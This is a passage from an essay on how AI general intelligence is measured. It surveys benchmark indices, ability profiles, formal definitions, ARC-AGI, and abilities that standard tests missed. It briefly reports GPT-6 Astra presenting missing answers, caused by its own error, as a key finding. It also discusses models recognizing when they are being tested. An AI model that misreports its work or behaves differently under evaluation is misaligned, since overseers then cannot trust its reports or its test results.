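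The same kind of difference has appeared in newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Gaps this small may not last. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, perhaps because Epoch AI had updated the index.

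### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together, and doesn't choose between them. There may be some underlying general capability, like *g* in people. Or companies may work hard on many separate areas at once, for example by buying training data for each, which would raise the scores together even without a general capability.

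The answer affects how far anyone can trust a general score beyond the benchmarks used to calculate it. If the score reflects an underlying capability, improving that capability should raise untested abilities too. If companies instead fund progress one area at a time, an ability that nobody funds will not improve even as the general score rises.

The same article contains evidence for both views. AI systems have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although their developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. On MirrorCode, which requires a system to write large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that progress spreads to tasks the systems weren't trained on. But when AI systems played a long strategy board game repeatedly, they showed little or no sign of learning from experience.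 General progress seems to spread quite far among tasks with clear answers, but there is less evidence about its spread to other tasks.

### Two tied models at work

Epoch AI has also tested leading models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against requirements that an employee would have to meet. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks.

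Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The systems generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgment.

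*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

A gap like this is less surprising than it looks. In the worked example, two random test-takers differ by an average of 1.13 standard deviations in any given ability. For two with the same total on the four tests, the average gap is still 0.75 standard deviations for an ability with a loading of 0.8, and 1.08 for one with a loading of 0.3. Companies usually choose between models near the top of the ranking, where general scores are close together and other differences matter most.

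The 17-point lead does not make Fable 5.2 the better worker everywhere. Epoch AI's test covers a small number of tasks from one organization. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Both results are compatible with a tie on the index. Someone who saw only the index would not know how much the choice of model depends on the job.

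### Profiles instead of a total

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues replaced the single total with a profile of abilities. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, including several kinds of reasoning, knowledge and metacognition, as well as features such as how unusual the question is. A language model rated each question on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). The team applied the scales to 63 tasks from existing benchmarks and tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

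An ability profile can explain a failure that an overall score would hide. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in mathematics but only 2 in metacognition. It will probably solve a hard equation, but it may fail an easier problem that requires it to notice a missing fact. Its average of 3 would not show this weakness.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular model would answer correctly. It predicted better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. Predicting success on unseen tasks is a harder test than showing that old scores correlate, and the result suggests that a tester can learn something about a new task without running the model on it.

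The scales also avoid a weakness of factor analysis. Factors come from differences between models, so they can change when researchers add new models to the sample, while a question's demands stay the same. But people chose the 18 scales and may have left something out. The "new" tasks also came from existing benchmarks, so the results do not show that the method would work on the messier tasks of an ordinary job.

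### What can a single score stand in for?

A single score is most useful when the gap between two systems is wide. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra scores about 166. From these scores alone, a reader could safely predict that Astra would do better on most written tasks, including ones neither model has been tested on. More detail may not be worth collecting for a rough ranking of models or a first decision about which ones to try.

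The score is a weaker guide to how much better one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may only rank models, as finishing places in a race rank runners without giving their times. An increase from 150 to 160 on the index may not be as large an improvement as an increase from 160 to 170.

An unimpressive total score also cannot rule out an unusually strong ability. In the worked example, a test-taker with an exactly average total has about a 3% chance of being in the top tenth on an ability with a loading of 0.8. For a loading of 0.3, the chance is about 9%, close to the 10% expected without any test results. Before using a total as evidence that a system lacks an ability, researchers need to know the ability's loading from recent models similar to that system.

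Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up the idea of an underlying intelligence altogether. They compared models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that a better score on one did not necessarily mean a better score on the other. They propose to measure breadth directly, as a model's average performance over a range of tasks:

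E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, and Q specifies how often each kind of task comes up. Dhar and colleagues would also report how performance falls as tasks get harder, because two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest.

This approach does not assume a general factor, and it suits a company that knows what work it needs done. For a general-purpose system, someone still has to decide what to include in Q.

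## Can a better definition of intelligence close the gaps?

With a good enough definition, test-makers might be able to decide on principle which abilities to include and how much each should count, instead of relying on their own taste or on whatever questions are available. The most ambitious attempt at such a definition avoids choosing abilities altogether.

### Success in every possible environment

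In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as success at goals across many environments and express that definition as a formula. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so an ability should count even if no human has it.

An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, which covers almost any game, problem or test. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change strategy.

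The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself.

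There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The accepted continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next number.

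The weights fall very fast as programs get longer. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth. One with a 40-bit program has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, which is about a billion times smaller. An agent that went from complete failure to perfection in the 40-bit environment would gain less than one that improved a millionth as much in the 10-bit environment.

On this measure, a specialized system such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They consider this the right result for a measure of general intelligence, and it probably is. But although the sum includes every ability that a computer could test, someone who saw only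 the total couldn't tell that Deep Blue can play chess, let alone beat the world champion.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. A tester could generate random programs and try the agent in each, but any finite sample would omit some environments.

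Legg and Hutter answer this well by separating the definition of intelligence from the tests for it, so that researchers can improve a test without redefining what it should measure. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence can pass every known test of randomness and still contain a pattern, and mathematicians can say so because they define randomness separately from the tests. Boring defined intelligence as whatever the tests measure, so under his definition no test could miss part of it.

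### The choice of reference machine

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs it. A game might take 10 bits to describe on a machine that has it built in and 40 bits on another. Switching machines changes the shortest program's length by no more than a fixed amount, however long the program is, so the choice usually doesn't matter in this branch of mathematics. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so a difference of 30 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

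Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of machine can distort scores. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. They define an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 1%, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 99%. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

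Leike and Hutter called these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural ones mathematically in 2010 and failed. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They may be right, but they offered no proof.

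Some critics also reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports connecting intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, simple environments aren't necessarily the ones people care about. A full description of an operating room would take an enormous number of bits, so skill at surgery would add almost nothing to the score.

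### Efficiency of learning

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition includes efficiency, but mainly efficiency at learning from experience.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), uses colored-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. In each puzzle, the examples serve as the experience, and the rule is the skill to be learned. No puzzle requires the solver to understand speech, know any history or deal with another person. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" here means learning within a single puzzle, not learning that builds up over time. A system could therefore get full marks without retaining anything it learned from one puzzle to the next.

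For more than six years, the tests also left out exploration. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, from the foundation that runs the tests, describes the first two versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence," in which everything the solver needs is on the page. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the system in small two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists what this version adds: exploration, planning, memory, alignment and the ability to work out what the goal is. The format of the earlier puzzles excluded these abilities, although Chollet's definition gave no obvious reason to do so.

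ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency more directly. The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system took, squared (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, its efficiency is one half and its score is 25%. Each level's score is capped at 115% and the total at 100%, so a system that learned five times as efficiently as people would look much like one that was slightly better than them. The count also starts when the system first sees the game, so the score includes no penalty for earlier practice on similar games, although Chollet's definition would require one.

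Scores on all three versions have risen quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best models passed 96% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. For comparison, about 75% of the people who tried a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle solved it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

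The foundation's standard harness now lets a model carry forward notes it selects. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), although Faisal notes that it needed a special adapter from its developer.

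The definition does not determine which of GPT-6 Astra's scores is correct. The higher score is probably better evidence of what the system can do, because people playing a new game do not have to forget their reasoning after each move. The lower score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, but acknowledges that the result then depends on the harness. A better harness could therefore raise a system's measured intelligence, even though giving a person a calculator does not make them more intelligent.

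*ARC Prize 2025* describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI." Choosing puzzles this way works very well for finding unmeasured weaknesses, but it is a poor way to find overlooked abilities because it excludes any task that is easy for an AI system and impossible for people.

### The breadth of an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten broad areas. They take these areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which builds on Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. Each area counts for 10% of the total. The table shows how many points out of ten two OpenAI models earned in each area.

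| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Starting from a map of human abilities led Hendrycks and colleagues to test whether a model can remember tomorrow what a user tells it today. Most benchmarks don't measure this ability, and both models scored zero. Developers often work around the problem by giving the model a long record of past work each time they run it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models seem more general than they are. The workaround is useful, but it requires a lot of computation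 and fails on jobs that take weeks.

Some of the finer weights are odd. Moving a mouse pointer quickly counts for 1%, the same as inferring an unstated rule from feedback and half as much as understanding what other people believe. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. The examples are also all in English.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, but it could not score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They want to measure human-level breadth, and they separately define other kinds of AI, including systems that could engineer a pandemic or attack power grids. Such a system could arrive before AGI, so a government that watched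 only the AGI score might not notice it.

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

### Average or weakest link?

GPT-5's total is the sum of its ten scores, 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Adding the scores means assuming that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. An alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Because GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, its geometric mean is zero however well it does elsewhere.

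Neither figure seems right. The average hides a severe deficit. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten area scores as well as the total. But a score of zero is absurd for a system that can do calculus and write clear prose. People with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle course, using a family of averages that includes both:

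M(p) = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢ^p ]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in area *i*, and n is the number of areas. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores matter more as p falls. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

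There is a complication with zeros. To keep them from wiping out the result, Fourati replaces them with 0.000001, on a scale where 1 is full marks. This is why Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. The replacement value is arbitrary, and it matters. With the area scores in the table above, a value of 0.001 would make the geometric mean 31%, while a millionth of a millionth would make it 4%. Fourati's own measure is less sensitive, but the change to 0.001 would still raise it from about 23% to 28%. (It starts at 23% here because Fourati worked from a total of 58%, one point above the published one.)

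The next table shows what would happen if GPT-5 got better at storing long-term memories and nothing else changed. The bottom two rows are hypothetical.

| Score for storing memories | Average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | about 23% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 39% | about 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | about 54% |

A model that remembered one item in a hundred would be barely more useful than one that remembered nothing, yet its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 39%. Such a jump is easier to defend when memory improves from 0% to 30%, because a model with some usable memory of past weeks could take on jobs that GPT-5 could not. Fourati simulated that improvement to show that fixing the weakest area can matter more than improving a strong one.

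As outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2. Those results were about 10% or 18%, depending on the version. This is weak evidence, since two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks for four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in how balanced they were.

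All these formulas use the same list of abilities, so changing the formula cannot reveal an ability that is not on the list. Fourati accepts that the tests have to cover every essential ability. The stricter averages may also make unusual strengths harder to see, because a very high result in one area barely raises the score when another area is near zero.

### A profile of ten faculties

Nineteen years after he and Hutter published the universal formula, Legg was one of the researchers behind *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which gives up on a single number. It divides the mind into ten faculties:

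- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. The resulting profile could show, for example, that a system beats 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at social cognition.

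Unlike a single total, a list like this can also reveal which tests are missing. The DeepMind team found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The framework came with a contest, described in Google's announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, that offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

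The framework's published profiles describe hypothetical systems, so it is too early to know how well the method works. The framework would also miss differences between systems that outperform everyone in the human sample, because percentiles stop at the top of that sample. A system slightly better than the best person in the sample and one a thousand times better would both be rated as outperforming 100% of people.

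The DeepMind team expects researchers to find mental processes in AI systems that people do not have. Such a process would not be on the framework's list of ten faculties, and there would be no human scores to compare it with. It might still affect a system's scores, because the framework measures what a system achieves and not how. For example, a nonhuman way of searching through possibilities would raise a system's problem-solving score if it made the system better at solving problems. But the profile would not show a process that did something outside the ten faculties.

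DeepMind's list and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues both draw on decades of research into the human mind, but they differ a lot. Mathematics is one of the ten areas on the Hendrycks list. DeepMind has no separate faculty for it, but does have faculties for attention and metacognition, which are not areas on the Hendrycks list. Storing and retrieving long-term memories takes up two of the Hendrycks areas and one of DeepMind's ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a weight of 10%, while DeepMind would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

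### Is every weighting arbitrary?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this kind of disagreement has no correct solution. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One model could rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, and another, about as plausible, could give the same system a very different number.

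Using people as the standard does not help, in their view, because it favors whatever our species does well. Humans are fairly narrow too. We cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea. Saying that a language model lacks general intelligence because it fails at something easy for us may be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they echolocate.

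Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways. They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it, and that a high IQ test score does not show that a system has it.

Leike and Hutter's theorem is a mathematical version of the same worry, since with suitable weights an agent that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion is easy to overstate, because some rankings hold under almost any weighting. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and better in seven. Anyone who gives some weight to at least one of those seven will rank GPT-5 higher, whatever the other weights are.

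The size of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 depends on how much weight each ability gets. If only knowledge, writing and mathematics count, and they count equally, GPT-5 scores 97% and GPT-4 scores 60%. If only speed and the two kinds of long-term memory count, both score 23%. The data support the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but not any particular claim about how much more.

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a weighting need not be arbitrary if someone chooses it for a stated purpose. Chen makes a similar point about definitions, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when people make a vague everyday concept precise, they should ask whether the result is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than the alternatives, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. Chen repeats his example of the word "fish," which once covered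 whales and seals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it was more useful to them, even though it departed from ordinary speech.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to help sort emergency patients. The hospital could weight each kind of case by how often it arrives and how much harm a mistake would do. Someone could check those weights against the hospital's records and show that they were wrong, but no one could do the same for the claim that hearing deserves exactly 10% of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could probably accept the hospital's weights, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their argument counts against a scale that is meant to serve every purpose or no particular purpose.

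Stating a test's purpose lets researchers defend what the test leaves out, but the test still leaves out just as much. The hospital's test would be well justified, but the staff would still not know whether the system could also break into the patient records, because sorting patients never requires it.

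## Which AI abilities came to light outside the standard tests?

The most direct evidence that tests overlook abilities is that AI systems have turned out to have abilities that standard tests had not shown. A test can miss an ability for three reasons. The definition of intelligence behind the test may exclude the ability, so nobody sets a task for it. The definition may include the ability, but the test conditions fail to elicit it. The test may also be too easy to show how strong the ability is. Only cases of the first kind directly support the claim that definitions determine what researchers overlook.

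### Reasoning step by step

In the early 2020s, researchers usually tested a language model's arithmetic by showing it a few questions with answers, then asking a new question that it had to answer immediately. When tested this way, larger models did little better than smaller ones on many multi-step problems.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues changed only the examples, writing out the working for eight sample problems. The models then began to write out their own working, and scores on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. PaLM, a Google model with no special training for the task, beat a version of GPT-3 that had such training. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), even the plain instruction "Let's think step by step" can elicit this kind of reasoning.

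Wei and colleagues also checked whether the models had just needed more computation. A model that printed a row of dots before its answer did about as badly as it did without them, and writing the working after the answer didn't help either. The steps themselves therefore seem to have helped, though only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

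GSM8K was designed to measure arithmetic reasoning, which nearly everyone counts as intelligence, but standard prompting did not elicit it. Researchers overlooked this ability because of how they prompted the model, not because of how they defined intelligence. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Finding flaws in software and ciphers

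Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for new standards. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

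For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

Anthropic had already found that the model could discover programming errors in almost any software, but HAWK's weakness was in the mathematics. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks could hardly have revealed this level of skill, because tests with answer keys normally contain only problems that someone has already solved. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale could hardly have revealed it either, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics.

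An Anthropic researcher nearly missed a second result because the first prompts did not elicit it. The researcher asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model made no attempt, treating improvement as impossible. The researcher then told it to look for genuinely new ideas and repeated the instruction several times over the following days, after which it found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. The full cipher remains secure.

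Anthropic and several universities have since built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks for measuring this ability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength ones, so the skill is not limited to one model. Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so the skill is recent and the standard tests had not missed it for long.

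### Locating photographs

In 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper showed OpenAI's o3 model a photo of a beach in Monterey, California, and it identified the beach correctly. Skeptics suspected that the file contained hidden location data. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes a more careful test that removed such data, flipped the pictures and used mostly private photos that were not online. o3 correctly placed a pile of rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal, and was about 110 miles off for a featureless plain near the border between Texas and New Mexico. It failed on a dorm room and a patch of lawn, and placed a Michigan house in Minnesota.

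In GeoGuessr, players guess where a street photo was taken. Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, reports that o3 narrowly beat a strong player over five rounds. Astral Codex Ten found that player's pictures too easy to separate good players from very good ones, since about half showed signs with place names. Informal tests can therefore have ceilings, just as official ones can.

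Standard vision benchmarks tested models on the contents of an image, such as what an object was or what a chart showed. Specialists studied how to work out where a photo was taken, but they used systems that compared it with huge reference collections or learned to sort photos by region. *GeoShield* (2025) calls general models' skill at locating photos unexpected because nobody had explicitly trained them for it. The model o3 may be an exception, since some users suspected OpenAI had trained it on GeoGuessr.

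*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models could locate 500 photos the researchers had taken in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. It compared the models with 268 people who had little experience of the task. On their first guess, the reasoning models placed about 12% of the photos within 564 meters of where they were taken. If we leave out the Claude models, which often gave no address, the reasoning models were about twice as likely as the people to be that close. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated the ability because they used landmarks, busy streets and low-resolution images. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested had some skill, and that they did best on pictures like those people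 post on social media.

In the latest measurement, *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on locating street scenes in which they could look and move around. On 42 rounds from world championship finals, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 kilometers. The better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 kilometers. The conditions differed, since the players had a map but only a minute per round, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

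Even this purpose-built test missed some of the ability. Across the models, 46% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or replied that it did not know. On a second set of locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered. The lower average mostly reflects how often GPT-5.2 guessed, and the higher one probably overstates its ability, since it may have answered only the easy locations.

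### Naming anonymous authors

Piper also privately tests new models by pasting in an unpublished draft and asking who wrote it. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a political column. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that the model also recognized her writing in a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Rival models mostly guessed other writers. Opus 4.7 could not identify her friends who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named people who knew them.

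Two months earlier, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had studied a related ability in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of an online forum who had linked to their professional profiles, removed the identifying details and gave a summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. People who post such links are easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They think a skilled human investigator would notice the same clues, and that the main change is the cost, which was between $1 and $4 per person.

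Piper's test involved no searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, later measured the ability to identify a writer from text alone on a larger scale, using 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or linked them to their authors, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Given one review, no list of candidates and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named its author 55% of the time. Picking at random from the 3,672 people on the conference's public list of reviewers would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

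Knowing the topic partly explains how models identify writers. Given only five keywords for each of 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 correctly suggested an author for 12% of them. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model saw the full text and had to name an author. The models' stated reasons are a poor guide to how they identified the writer. Piper found many of them nonsensical. Desai and colleagues found that about 96% of the checkable claims in such explanations were true, but a true fact about a writer may not be what led the model to the name.

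Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it rated as most familiar. Common definitions of intelligence give little or no credit for identifying people from their writing. A test based on what an educated adult can do has no reason to include the task, because such an adult can't recognize thousands of strangers by their prose. Chollet's definition would discount the skill because it relies on an enormous amount of prior reading. Legg and Hutter's definition would count it, at least in principle.

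### Recognizing a test

In 2024, while Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could retrieve information, the model remarked unprompted that someone might be testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes this episode and the research that followed. A dataset from the same year included questions about whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. By 2025, researchers had found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often work out the purpose of a test of its behavior.

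In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from prompts written for real use. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so all six models carry some information about the difference. This doesn't show that they think "this is a test," because test prompts may just have a different style, and a model can register a style without acting on it.

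Retrieval tests, like nearly all benchmarks, score whether the answer is right, so a model gets no credit for an accurate remark about the test itself. Unlike skill at locating photos, the ability to recognize a test can affect how researchers should interpret other scores. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its results are a misleading guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

### Solving problems in large groups

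In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize. The agents proved that the standard equations for fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit. About 10,000 agents worked at once, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The agents took 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

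Most tests measure one copy of a model working alone. A definition of intelligence as a property of a single system has no obvious place for what 10,000 copies achieve together, although one could treat the group as one large system. The difference can be enormous even if the agents never cooperate. Suppose, with an invented number, that one agent has a 0.03% chance of solving a problem. A test of that agent would almost certainly record a failure. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

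1 − 0.9997^10,000 ≈ 95%

Someone still has to find the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because computers can check a formal proof.

OpenAI's result does not show how much the group of agents contributed, because the company's account includes no comparison with a single agent. The company also used a new model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, replaced it with an improved version partway through, and passed useful ideas from one group to another. A group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so a famous result did not always require thousands of agents.

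The work on HAWK includes a small example of actual cooperation. Two agents were exploring the same idea, and one rejected it too early. The other found a way to make it work, and after more messages they agreed on the attack. A single agent might have given up at the same point, but one incident can't show how often a partner prevents that.

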